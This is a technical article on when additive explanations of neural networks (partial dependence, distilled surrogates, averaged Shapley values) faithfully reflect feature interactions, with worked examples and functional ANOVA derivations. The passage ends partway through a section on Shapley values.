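# Additive explanations of neural networks with feature interactions: when they are faithful

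## Additive explanations, feature interactions and what faithfulness means

An additive explanation of a neural network describes the network's predictions as a sum of contributions, one from each input feature. It is usually a set of graphs. For a network that predicts hourly rentals in a city bicycle hire scheme, there would be one graph for temperature, one for humidity, one for the hour of the day, and so on. Reading a value off each graph and adding the values gives a prediction. Such explanations suit tabular data, in which each row is a case (an hour, a patient, a loan) and each column is a meaningful feature. However, a network's predictions also depend on combinations of features, whose effects a sum of one-feature graphs cannot fully express.

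This kind of explanation ignores the network's inner workings. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) write a prediction as F(x), where x = (x₁, …, xₚ) is a row of feature values and F is the function produced by the learning procedure. A trained network can be written the same way, since it takes a row and returns a number. In regression, the number is the predicted quantity. In yes-or-no classification, it is a score, often the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

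An additive function is a constant plus a sum of functions that each depend on one feature:

g(x) = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Each individual function can have any shape, including bends and jumps. Its plot over the range of its feature is an effect curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, call these curves feature shapes and contrast them with feature attributions, which compress a feature's contribution into a single number. Unlike a single number, a curve can show that demand for bicycles rises with temperature up to some point and then falls.

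*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so the plotted curves show exactly how the model computes a prediction. An ordinary network is not built this way, and its F generally contains interactions.

Two features interact when the same change in one changes the output by different amounts depending on the value of the other. Gao and Sun (2026) illustrate this with two small tables in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. In the first, the output is 100, 90 and 70 as x₁ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 while x₂ is 0, and it is 120, 110 and 90 when x₂ is 1. Raising x₂ adds 20 whatever x₁ is, so the table is additive, even though the effect of x₁ is not a straight line. The second table is the same except that the final 90 is replaced by 130. Raising x₂ now adds 20, 20 and 60, so no sum of a function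 of x₁ and a function of x₂ can produce all six outputs.

Whether a function is additive also depends on the scale of its output. Suppose two binary features each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0. The features don't interact on that scale. They do on the probability scale, because the first feature to switch on raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.88, while the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98. Tan and colleagues explain classifiers on the log-odds scale, while Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use probabilities, so the two groups' results for classifiers concern different functions F.

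### The smallest failure

Exclusive-or takes two binary features and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network has learned it perfectly, and the four possible inputs are equally common in the data.

| x₁ | x₂ | Network output | Best additive fit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

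No additive function can match the third column. For any additive function g, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(0,1) + g(1,0), because both sums contain the constant twice and each curve's values at 0 and 1. For exclusive-or, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

The additive function with the smallest mean squared error is the constant 0.5. The average output is 0.5 both among the rows with x₁ = 0 and among those with x₁ = 1, and the same holds for x₂. Neither feature shifts the average on its own, so both effect curves are flat. The mean squared error of this fit is 0.25, which is also the variance of the output. The additive share, the fraction of the variance of the network's output that the best additive function reproduces, is therefore zero. Yet the output depends entirely on the two features, so a flat effect curve does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

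Most interactions are only partly hidden. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that AND and OR are both a rescaled exclusive-or plus main effects, which are the single-feature parts of a function. On the same four rows, the best additive fit to AND is −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which gives two rising curves and an additive share of two thirds. The remainder is the exclusive-or pattern again, at plus or minus 0.25. A remainder like this, left after removing every single-feature part, is called a pure interaction.

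How much of an interaction is pure depends on the data as well as the function. If x₁ equals 1 in 80% of the rows, independently of x₂, the average output of exclusive-or is 0.8 at x₂ = 0 and 0.2 at x₂ = 1. The curve for x₂ then falls steeply, although the same network gave a flat line on balanced data.

Two methods of drawing effect curves matter most for networks. Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value in every row, leaves the other features at their observed values, and averages the network's predictions. Repeating this across the feature's range gives its curve. A distilled additive surrogate is an additive model trained to reproduce the network's outputs instead of the original labels. Its curves are the ones whose sum comes closest to F on the training rows. Selbæk and Hammer stress that a surrogate adjusts its curves so that their sum approximates the network, whereas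 partial dependence curves are computed before they are summed. On balanced exclusive-or, both methods return two flat lines, because partial dependence averages one 0 and one 1 at every setting and the surrogate can do no better than predict 0.5 everywhere.

### Why ordinary networks contain interactions

A neural network's architecture makes it likely to contain feature interactions that are absent from the data. A hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative totals with zero. One such unit is enough to create an interaction. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the AND function when the inputs are binary.

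In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove that features can interact in a feedforward network only if they feed, directly or through earlier layers, into a common hidden unit. A common unit usually does create an interaction. Since the weights of a trained network are generally nonzero, its connections alone would imply that every feature interacts with every other, though with varying strength. Such a network can represent a purely additive function only if the interactions from its many units cancel in the final sum, and training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee exact cancellation. In a revised version of *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) find that networks have difficulty modeling an additive function accurately. They attribute this to layers that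 combine all the features and so introduce combinations absent from the original function.

In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) isolated the effect by training networks with three hidden layers on pure noise. The data had 1,500 rows of 25 random features, with random labels unrelated to the features. To measure the interactions the networks had learned, the researchers fitted decision trees of increasing depth to the networks' outputs, so that each depth captured what shallower trees had missed. The networks had learned interactions of several orders, all spurious because the labels were random. This is partly because 25 features form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, each of which is a chance to fit noise. The measuring method exaggerates high-order interactions when the trees are fitted to few samples, but in the paper's tests on known functions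 this error shrank as the sample grew.

Gao and Sun argue that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none. Their insurance example shows how hard it is to tell from one model alone which interactions are in the data. They trained two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of a French motor insurance dataset. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern of the first model's strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the pattern of its fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region.

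A large part of the interaction in a network also seems to add little to its accuracy, while a smaller part seems to carry real predictive information. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trained a small network on California house prices with an added penalty on interactions. A light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. This evidence comes from one dataset and one small architecture. Effect curves leave out the pure part of both kinds of interaction, and they don't show which kind is missing.

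### Three comparisons and two levels of ground truth

Because a network can disagree with the data, an explanation can be correct in more than one sense. Friedman and Popescu distinguish the fitted function F from a target function F*, the best possible predictor, which F only approximates. In a synthetic experiment, F* is the data-generating function, a formula the researcher uses to compute labels, perhaps adding noise, before training a network on them. With real data, nobody knows F*, so researchers have to use the observed labels in its place.

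Fidelity is how closely the predictions of the explanation g match the outputs of the network F. Accuracy is how closely the predictions of either g or F match the true labels or the true function. Tan and colleagues measure both the fidelity and the accuracy of their explanations. Selbæk and Hammer also measure both, scoring each explanation on held-out rows against the network's output and against the labels.

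Variations on the exclusive-or example show that the three comparisons can give completely different results. The entries below are root-mean-square errors over the four balanced rows, where the explanation is the best additive fit to the network.

| Situation | Explanation against network | Explanation against true function | Network against true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is exclusive-or and the network has learned it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
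| The truth is exclusive-or and the network outputs 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The truth is x₁ + x₂ and the network adds a spurious exclusive-or pattern of ±0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the second situation, the flat curves describe the network perfectly, even though the network is useless. In the third, the explanation predicts the truth better than the network does because it leaves out a spurious interaction that the network computes. Someone who checked only the explanation's accuracy would rate it flawless and miss that interaction, which could matter a great deal when auditing the network before use. High accuracy is therefore no evidence of high fidelity, and a gap between the curves and the true function does not by itself show whether the error comes from the network or the explanation.

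Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between two kinds of ground truth. The first concerns the data-generating process and the features that are really responsible for the label. The second concerns the fitted model and the features that influence its prediction, even when the model relies on spurious correlations. An explanation is faithful to a network if it is right about the second. A faithful explanation may be wrong about the data-generating process, and it should be wrong if the network has learned something false.

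Researchers often want to use explanations of a model to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines this practice in business research. It simulates 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each from known formulas with linear, squared and pairwise interaction terms. For each dataset, it selects the best-performing predictive model from several families and compares explanations of that model with the true relationship between features and outcome. This is a fair test of claims about the data, but a test of faithfulness would also need a separate measurement of how far each model departed from the formula behind its data.

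Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that explanations with similar fidelity scores can still give inconsistent pictures of a model. This can happen with additive explanations when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every row, a rising curve for x₁ and a flat one for x₂ would have the same fidelity as the reverse, because fidelity is measured on the sum of the curves. But people read the curves one at a time, so the two explanations would look different to them.

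Suppose a network F learned from data generated by F*, and we draw effect curves from F. To judge whether the curves are faithful, we therefore need to know which parts of F they retain, which parts they drop, and whether they show the behaviour of F or of F*.

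## How partial dependence and distillation produce their curves

Partial dependence runs the network on altered copies of the data and averages the outputs. Distillation fits an additive model to the network's outputs on the original data.

### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed partial dependence for plotting models built from many decision trees, and pointed out that it also applies to neural networks and other black boxes. For feature j, the height of the curve at a value z is

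PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾, …, xⱼ = z, …, xₚ⁽ⁱ⁾)

where i runs over the n rows of data. The computation is a loop:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Copy the dataset and overwrite the feature's whole column with the first grid value.
3. Run the network on every altered row and average the outputs. This average is the height of the curve at that grid value.
4. Repeat for the other grid values, and then for the other features.

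Suppose a network computes F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and the dataset has three rows: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 3) and C = (2, 0). The network outputs 0, 8 and 4 on these rows, with a mean of 4. The loop gives the following results.

| Value set in every row | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
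| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| x₂ = 3 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 8 |

The last column holds both curves. The largest output, 13, comes from the combination (2, 3), which doesn't occur in the data.

These curves need adjusting before they can be added up, because each is an average of complete predictions and so already includes the network's mean output. For row B, the two heights add up to 4 + 8 = 12, but the network's output is 8. The sums for the three rows are 3, 12 and 9, and their average is 8, twice the network's mean. With p features, the average would be about p times the network's mean.

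Centring fixes this by subtracting from each curve its own average over the rows, then adding the network's mean output once. Here both curves average 4. The centred curve for x₁ is −3, 0 and 3, and the one for x₂ is −2 at 0 and 4 at 3. Adding them to the mean output of 4 gives −1, 8 and 5 for the three rows, against true outputs of 0, 8 and 4. Centring moves a curve up or down without changing its shape, so the remaining errors come from the interaction term x₁x₂.

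Friedman centres each curve by subtracting its average over the data, as do Selbæk and Hammer. Read literally, the formula in the revised paper by Tan and colleagues instead subtracts the average over the feature's possible values, which gives rare values as much weight as common ones. In the example, the curve for x₂ averages 5 over its two values but 4 over the three rows, so subtracting the average over values would make every prediction 1 too low. Placing grid points at quantiles, with about equally many rows between neighbouring points, largely removes the difference.

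The main drawback of the loop is that it runs the network once for every combination of row, grid value and feature. The bicycle hire dataset that Tan and colleagues use has about 17,000 rows and 12 features, so a grid of 25 values would take 5.1 million runs. Friedman suggests using a sample of the rows. Selbæk and Hammer use 300 rows and a 25-point grid, which would reduce the total to 90,000. Friedman also has a shortcut for decision trees that computes the averages from the branches without going back to the data, but it depends on the structure of trees and doesn't work for networks.

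### Distillation

Distillation began as a way of compressing a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) by training the student on the teacher's outputs. Tan and colleagues use it for explanation by making the student additive. They run the network once on each row and record its output: the predicted quantity in regression, or the log-odds in classification. They then choose a constant h₀ and one curve per feature to minimise

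(1/n) Σᵢ [F(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − h₀ − h₁(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾) − … − hₚ(xₚ⁽ⁱ⁾)]²

Distillation needs no labels, so it can use new rows of data. The network runs once per row, or 17,000 times for the whole bicycle dataset. Most of the computation goes into fitting the curves jointly to the network's outputs.

The curves need some restriction on their shape. On the three rows above, a surrogate with unrestricted curves could use a constant of 4, a curve for x₁ with heights −4, 4 and 0, and a flat curve for x₂. It would reproduce all three outputs exactly but predict 0 for a new row (0, 3), where the network's output is 3. More rows and limits on how freely a curve can bend both make such errors less likely. Tan and colleagues try two kinds of curve, one built from trees and one from splines.

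A regression tree with a single feature divides the feature's range into a few intervals and predicts a constant in each, so its graph is a step function. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) describes how to build smooth-looking curves from many small trees by cyclic gradient boosting. Each feature's curve is initially zero everywhere. The algorithm computes the residuals (the outputs minus the current predictions), fits a small tree to them using only the first feature, and adds the tree to that feature's curve. It repeats this for each of the other features in turn, updating the residuals each time, then starts again at the first. Because each tree uses only one feature, the resulting model can't include interactions.

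On the three-row example, with a starting constant of 4, the residuals are −4, 4 and 0. The best two-step tree for x₁ separates row A from the other two and predicts −4, 2 and 2, which leaves residuals of 0, 2 and −2. The tree for x₂ then separates row B from the other two and predicts −1, 2 and −1. After one cycle, the sum of squared residuals falls from 32 to 2.

A single tree depends heavily on which rows are in the sample. Bagging reduces this dependence by fitting many trees to random resamples of the rows and averaging them. Lou and colleagues average 100 trees in each round of fitting and use the error on held-out rows to decide when to stop. Bagged trees with only two to four steps worked better than larger ones on most of the 12 datasets they compared.

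The fixed order of the features matters too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared cyclic boosting with a greedy version that always adds the next tree to the most useful feature. They trained both to predict reoffending from records of criminal defendants. The prediction losses were almost the same, at 0.586 and 0.589, but the greedy model showed little or no effect of race while the cyclic one showed a much larger effect. These models learned from real labels, but anyone building a surrogate with the same algorithms would have to make the same choice between them.

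**Splines.** A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots. Since it is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, fitting an additive model of splines reduces to a linear regression on those blocks, and all the curves come out together. To stop the curves from chasing noise, the fit adds a penalty on curvature to the squared error:

λ Σⱼ ∫ [hⱼ″(x)]² dx

A very large λ forces every curve towards a straight line, while a small λ lets the curves follow the outputs closely. Tan and colleagues use cubic regression splines from the R package mgcv and choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each setting on rows left out of the fit.

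### How the fitting distorts the curves

Trees adapt well to sudden changes but give jagged curves, especially where there are few rows. Splines give smoother curves but adapt poorly to sudden changes. Chang and colleagues found a clear case in intensive-care records, where one feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Hospitals usually didn't measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The risk of death therefore drops sharply at exactly 332. Additive trees reproduced the drop, but the spline couldn't, and it distorted the curve between 300 and 600, understating the risk for patients in that range.

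They also tested the reverse case by generating labels from a smooth spline model of the same kind of records. The tree models still put an abrupt jump in the blood pressure curve at 225 and a drop at 175, where the true curve was smooth. So a tree curve can contain a false step, and a spline curve can miss a real one. Fitting both kinds of model is a simple check. On the five real datasets that Tan and colleagues used, the two surrogates of the same network had similar curves, which suggests neither kind of distortion was large there.

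Partial dependence has no smoothing penalty, yet Tan and colleagues found its curves "much too smooth" on real data. Averaging is part of the reason. Take a network with the single hidden unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let x₂ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any one row, the output is flat until x₁ reaches 1 − x₂, then rises linearly. Because this bend falls in a different place for each row, the average over all rows is a smooth parabola, x₁²/2. But averaging can't explain why partial dependence is smoother than the surrogates. When features are independent, the average output at each feature value is also the best additive fit, so a surrogate fitted to enough rows converges on the same parabola. The extra smoothness on real data probably comes more from correlated features.

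### Curves from explanations of single predictions

Some popular methods explain one prediction at a time, giving each feature a numerical contribution for each row. Tan and colleagues turn these contributions into a curve for each feature by averaging them over all rows that share a value of that feature. For example, the height of the temperature curve at 10 degrees is the average temperature contribution over all rows where the temperature is 10 degrees.

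They do this first with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. The Shapley value of feature j in a row x is

φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [F_S∪{j}(x) − F_S(x)]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in it. F_S(x) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values from row x and the rest take theirs from the rows of the dataset. The difference in brackets is the change in the average prediction when j is added to S. The weight is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With 12 features there are 4,096 sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

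With only two features, there are two orderings. The Shapley value of x₁ is half of PD₁(x₁) minus the mean output, plus half of F(x) minus PD₂(x₂). For the three-row example this gives:

| Row | Network output | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Mean plus both values | Mean plus averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B (1, 3) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C (2, 0) | 4 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

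Within each row, the Shapley values add up exactly to the network's output minus its mean, but the curves' values do not. Rows A and C both have x₂ = 0, yet x₂ contributes −1.5 in one and −2.5 in the other because its effect depends on x₁. The curve for x₂ can have only one height at x₂ = 0, so it takes the average, −2.

Few rows share exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so Selbæk and Hammer divide each such feature's range into 20 bins with roughly equal numbers of rows, merge any bin with fewer than 10 rows into its neighbour, average the Shapley values in each bin, and join the averages with straight lines. The number of bins affects how smooth the curve looks, and they didn't test other settings.

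The second conversion uses gradients. The gradient with respect to a feature is the rate at which the network's output changes as that feature changes, at a given row. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution for that row, and averaging the contributions at each value of the feature gives its curve. The prediction is the network's output with all features at zero plus the sum of the curves. This is exact for a linear network. In the example, it gives 11 for row B instead of 8, because x₁ contributes 5 × 1 and x₂ contributes 2 × 3, and each contribution includes the whole interaction term x₁x₂ = 3.

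Gradient curves can also fail more severely when a few gradients are extreme. Tan and colleagues trained a small network, with one hidden layer of eight units, on the Magic classification dataset. The error of the gradient curves in reproducing the network's log-odds was 35.40, compared with 1.29 for averaged Shapley values and 1.12 for the tree surrogate. Of the individual gradients, 99% lay between −5.6 and 6, but three were above 1,000 and 13 were below −1,000. These 16 values were enough to produce extreme predictions for several rows. Gradients can be this large because a function can be extremely steep over a very short distance, whereas a Shapley value is an average of differences between network outputs and so can't exceed their range. Tan and colleagues warn that overfitted networks in particular may have such gradients. A median or a cap on extreme values would presumably help,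 though they don't report trying either.

### The scale of the output

For a classifier, the curves also depend on whether F is the log-odds L or the probability 1/(1 + e^−L). Converting log-odds to probability doesn't preserve sums because the conversion is nonlinear.

Suppose a network predicts whether a borrower will default from two yes-or-no warning signs, and the four combinations of signs are equally common. The log-odds of default are −4 when neither sign is present. The first sign adds 2 and the second adds 4, so the network is additive on the log-odds scale.

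| Warning signs present | Log-odds | Probability | Best additive fit to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −0.052 |
| First only | −2 | 0.119 | 0.189 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.500 | 0.570 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 0.811 |

On the probability scale, the first warning sign adds 0.10 when the second is absent and 0.38 when it is present. The best additive fit is therefore off by 0.07 for every probability, and it predicts a negative probability of default for borrowers with no warning signs. The additive share is still about 96%, so a high share doesn't guarantee sensible predictions in every row.

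The network can also be additive in probability but not in log-odds. For example, if the two signs add 0.1 and 0.4 to a starting probability of 0.1, the first sign adds 0.81 to the log-odds without the second and only 0.41 with it. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines interactions separately for each scale. Some interactions, however, are present whichever scale is used. In exclusive-or, switching on x₁ raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1. This reversal appears on both scales because log-odds and probability always rise and fall together.

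The choice of scale also determines which differences count as large. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction supported by two redundant cues. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The cue looks almost irrelevant on the probability scale, even though the drop in log-odds is about as large as that from a probability of 0.85 to 0.50. Fitting a surrogate to log-odds therefore gives a lot of weight to differences among nearly certain predictions, which a user may not care about.

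A partial dependence curve also cannot be converted between probability and log-odds after it is drawn. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. If half the rows have log-odds of 0 and half have 4, the average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is only 0.74. Anyone who wants the curve on the other scale has to convert each output and then average again.

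Like Tan and colleagues, Friedman uses a logarithmic score for classifiers. Selbæk and Hammer agree that log-odds are arguably more principled, but use probabilities because their comparison includes ensembles of decision trees. These often output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to cut them off at an arbitrary limit. On one dataset, where 60% of the predictions were at these extremes, the summed partial dependence curves had an R² of −2.11 against the model, far worse than always predicting the model's mean. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this entirely to the cut-off. A network classifier usually computes finite log-odds in its last layer before converting them to a probability, so using those log-odds directly avoids the problem.

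## What the curves keep of an interaction when features are independent

Features are independent when knowing the values of some gives no information about the values of the others. This is rare in real data, but it is the case with a complete mathematical answer. With independent features, partial dependence, distillation and averaged Shapley values all estimate the same curves, which contain the part of each interaction that remains after averaging over the other features.

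### Separating main effects from pure interactions

A formula doesn't settle which part of a function is an interaction. The product x₁x₂ seems to have no single-feature part, yet for all values of the two features

x₁x₂ = −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The right-hand side has two single-feature terms and a different interaction. Lengerich and colleagues point out that effects can move between main effects and interactions in this way without changing any prediction. Two people could therefore report different main effects for the same network and both describe its outputs correctly.

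The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition removes this ambiguity. It dates from Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), a study of statistics that average a function over selections of independent observations. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) developed measures of how much each variable or group of variables influences a model's output. Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to machine-learning models in 2004.

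The decomposition has one term for every set of features. With three features there are eight:

F = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃ + f₁₂₃

Here f₀ is a constant, f₁ depends only on x₁, f₁₂ depends only on x₁ and x₂, and so on. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, set out Hooker's rule for finding each term: average the output with the term's own features held at given values, then subtract the terms for all smaller sets. Write E[F] for the average output over the distribution of inputs, and E[F | x₁] for the average over inputs that share a given value of x₁. Then

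- f₀ = E[F]
- f₁ = E[F | x₁] − f₀
- f₁₂ = E[F | x₁, x₂] − f₁ − f₂ − f₀

and f₁₂₃ is whatever remains of F after subtracting the other seven terms, so the sum is exact.

When features are independent, each term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its features. For example, if we hold x₁ fixed and average f₁₂ over x₂, the first part of the formula becomes E[F | x₁] and f₂ averages to zero, which leaves E[F | x₁] − f₁ − f₀ = 0. So f₁₂ is a pure interaction, meaning it contributes nothing to the average effect of x₁ or x₂ alone.

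The terms are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. This is because one of the two always contains a feature that the other lacks, and averaging the product over that feature alone gives zero. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the variances of the terms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for independent features and explains that it fails for dependent ones.

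When features are independent, the main effects are centred partial dependence curves. Partial dependence sets x₁ to a value z in every row and averages the predictions, whereas E[F | x₁ = z] averages only over inputs where x₁ already equals z. The other features have the same distribution in both cases, so the two averages are equal. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) notes that both kinds of average also give the same full decomposition, functional ANOVA. Functional ANOVA originally assumed that every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) explains that using each feature's actual distribution instead gives terms that correspond to partial dependence plots for one and two features.

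### Why partial dependence gives the best additive fit

Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, the additive function with the smallest mean squared error against the model is the mean output plus the centred partial dependence curves. They describe the link to functional ANOVA as already known. Their proof uses the geometry of function spaces, but the argument also works with ordinary averages.

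Let g = f₀ + f₁ + … + fₚ be the sum of the mean and the centred curves, and let r = F − g be the remainder.

1. The remainder averages to zero at every value of every feature. Among inputs with xⱼ = z, the network's output averages f₀ + fⱼ(z). So does g, because the other curves average to zero whatever the value of xⱼ.
2. Take any rival additive function a. The difference d = g − a is also additive, so it is a constant plus one function dⱼ of each feature.
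3. The product of r and d averages to zero. To see this for one piece dⱼ, group the inputs by their value of xⱼ. Within each group, dⱼ is constant and r averages to zero, so their product does too. The constant in d contributes nothing either, because r averages to zero overall.
4. The rival's error is F − a = r + d. Its mean square is E[r²] + 2E[rd] + E[d²], and the middle term is zero. This is larger than E[r²] unless the rival is the same function as g.

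The proof holds for curves of any shape. It also applies to the distilled surrogate, which minimises the same squared error and so recovers the same partial dependence curves, given enough rows and sufficiently flexible curves.

Rescaling the curves therefore cannot recover any of the lost interaction or improve the fit. Stretching the temperature curve by 20%, or choosing the best multiplier for each curve with a regression, gives another additive function, which can't fit better than the original sum. The best multiplier for each curve is 1, unless the curve is completely flat, in which case its multiplier makes no difference.

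Selbæk and Hammer tested the corollary on synthetic data with eight independent, normally distributed features. The formula for the labels combined an additive part with the products x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₅x₆, which supplied between 0% and 75% of the variance. They trained several kinds of model, fitted a multiplier for each partial dependence curve on the training rows, and measured the change in R² on held-out rows. For neural networks, R² changed by at most 0.3%, even with the strongest interactions. For random forests, the fitted multipliers lowered R² by 1.5% to 4.1% compared with multipliers of 1. This is consistent with the corollary, which concerns unlimited data, because multipliers fitted to a finite sample can pick up noise.

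### The additive share

The additive share of the network's variance follows directly from the decomposition:

additive share = [Var(f₁) + … + Var(fₚ)] / Var(F) = 1 − E[r²] / Var(F)

The rest of the variance lies in the pure interactions. This definition depends only on the network and the distribution of its inputs, not on any explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that no other additive description could have captured the missing variance, so it is not a defect of partial dependence. They note that Christoph Molnar and colleagues had already used essentially the same quantity, subtracted from one, to compare the complexity of models.

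Selbæk and Hammer also argue that explaining a complex model additively loses the same information as fitting an additive model to the data, but this is true only if the complex model has learned the data-generating function. If that function is additive and the network has learned a spurious interaction, an additive model fitted to enough data loses nothing, while additive curves drawn from the network leave out the spurious interaction. The network's additive share can therefore be lower than that of the data-generating function, so a low share is not evidence that the data contain strong interactions.

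### One formula, two input ranges

Two networks that compute the same formula can have very different additive shares, because the share also depends on the inputs. Suppose F = x₁x₂ exactly. To compute the partial dependence curve for x₁, we set x₁ to z in every row and average z·x₂. The result is z times the mean of x₂, so the slope of the curve is the mean of x₂.

| | Both features uniform on [0, 1] | Both features uniform on [−1, 1] |
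|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 1/4 | 0 |
| Centred curve for x₁ | ½(x₁ − ½) | flat at 0 |
| Centred curve for x₂ | ½(x₂ − ½) | flat at 0 |
| Pure interaction | (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | x₁x₂ |
| Variance of each curve | 1/48 | 0 |
| Variance of the pure interaction | 1/144 | 1/9 |
| Variance of the output | 7/144 | 1/9 |
| Additive share | 6/7 | 0 |

On [0, 1], the two curves together have a variance of 1/24, which is six sevenths of the total. On [−1, 1], the curves are flat and the output is a pure interaction.

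This is because raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by x₂. When x₂ lies between 0 and 1, that change is never negative, and the curve rises with a slope of ½, the average change. When x₂ lies between −1 and 1, raising x₁ increases the output for half of the inputs and decreases it for the other half, so the changes cancel. Selbæk and Hammer rely on this cancellation in their synthetic data. Their features all have a mean of zero, so the three products do not affect any curve, and the researchers can choose the additive share of the formula freely.

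If x₁ and x₂ are independent with the same mean m and the same variance s², the additive share of x₁x₂ is 2m² / (2m² + s²). On the range from 1 to 2, the share is 98%. For two binary features that each equal 1 with probability ½, the product is the AND function and the formula gives two thirds, as before. The best additive fit to AND is −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, the same as on [0, 1]. The share is lower for AND than on [0, 1] because every input is at a corner of the square, where this fit is off by ¼.

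Shifting the features before training wouldn't change the share. Subtracting ½ from both features on [0, 1] would centre their ranges on zero, but to give the same outputs, a network trained on the shifted features u₁ and u₂ would have to learn (u₁ + ½)(u₂ + ½), which has the same curves and the same share of 6/7. The share depends on where the data lie relative to the point at which the effect of a feature changes sign.

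However, choosing different rows can change the share a great deal. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂ with both features ranging from −1 to 1, and an analyst draws its curves using only the rows where both are positive. The share rises from 0 to 6/7 and the flat curves slope upward, although the network hasn't changed. A reported additive share therefore means little without a description of the rows used to compute it.

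Even a high share can hide large differences between cases. On [0, 1], the curve for x₁ has a slope of ½ everywhere, but x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ = 0 and twice the effect the curve shows when x₂ = 1.

An interaction can also make the curves change with time when no single-feature term in the formula does. Langbein and colleagues study models of the log-hazard, the logarithm of the momentary risk of an event such as death. Suppose the log-hazard at time t is 2x₁ + t·x₁x₂, with both features independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Only the interaction term changes with time, but the curve for x₁ has a slope of 2 + t/2, so it gets steeper as t grows. Langbein and colleagues prove that time dependence in a single interaction can spread in this way to the terms for smaller sets of features, but never to the terms for larger sets that contain the interaction.

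### Averaged Shapley values

Shapley values treat interactions differently from partial dependence in each row, but the difference disappears on averaging. With two features, the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of PD₁ minus the mean output, which is f₁, and F minus PD₂, which is f₁ + f₁₂. So

φ₁ = f₁ + ½f₁₂ and φ₂ = f₂ + ½f₁₂

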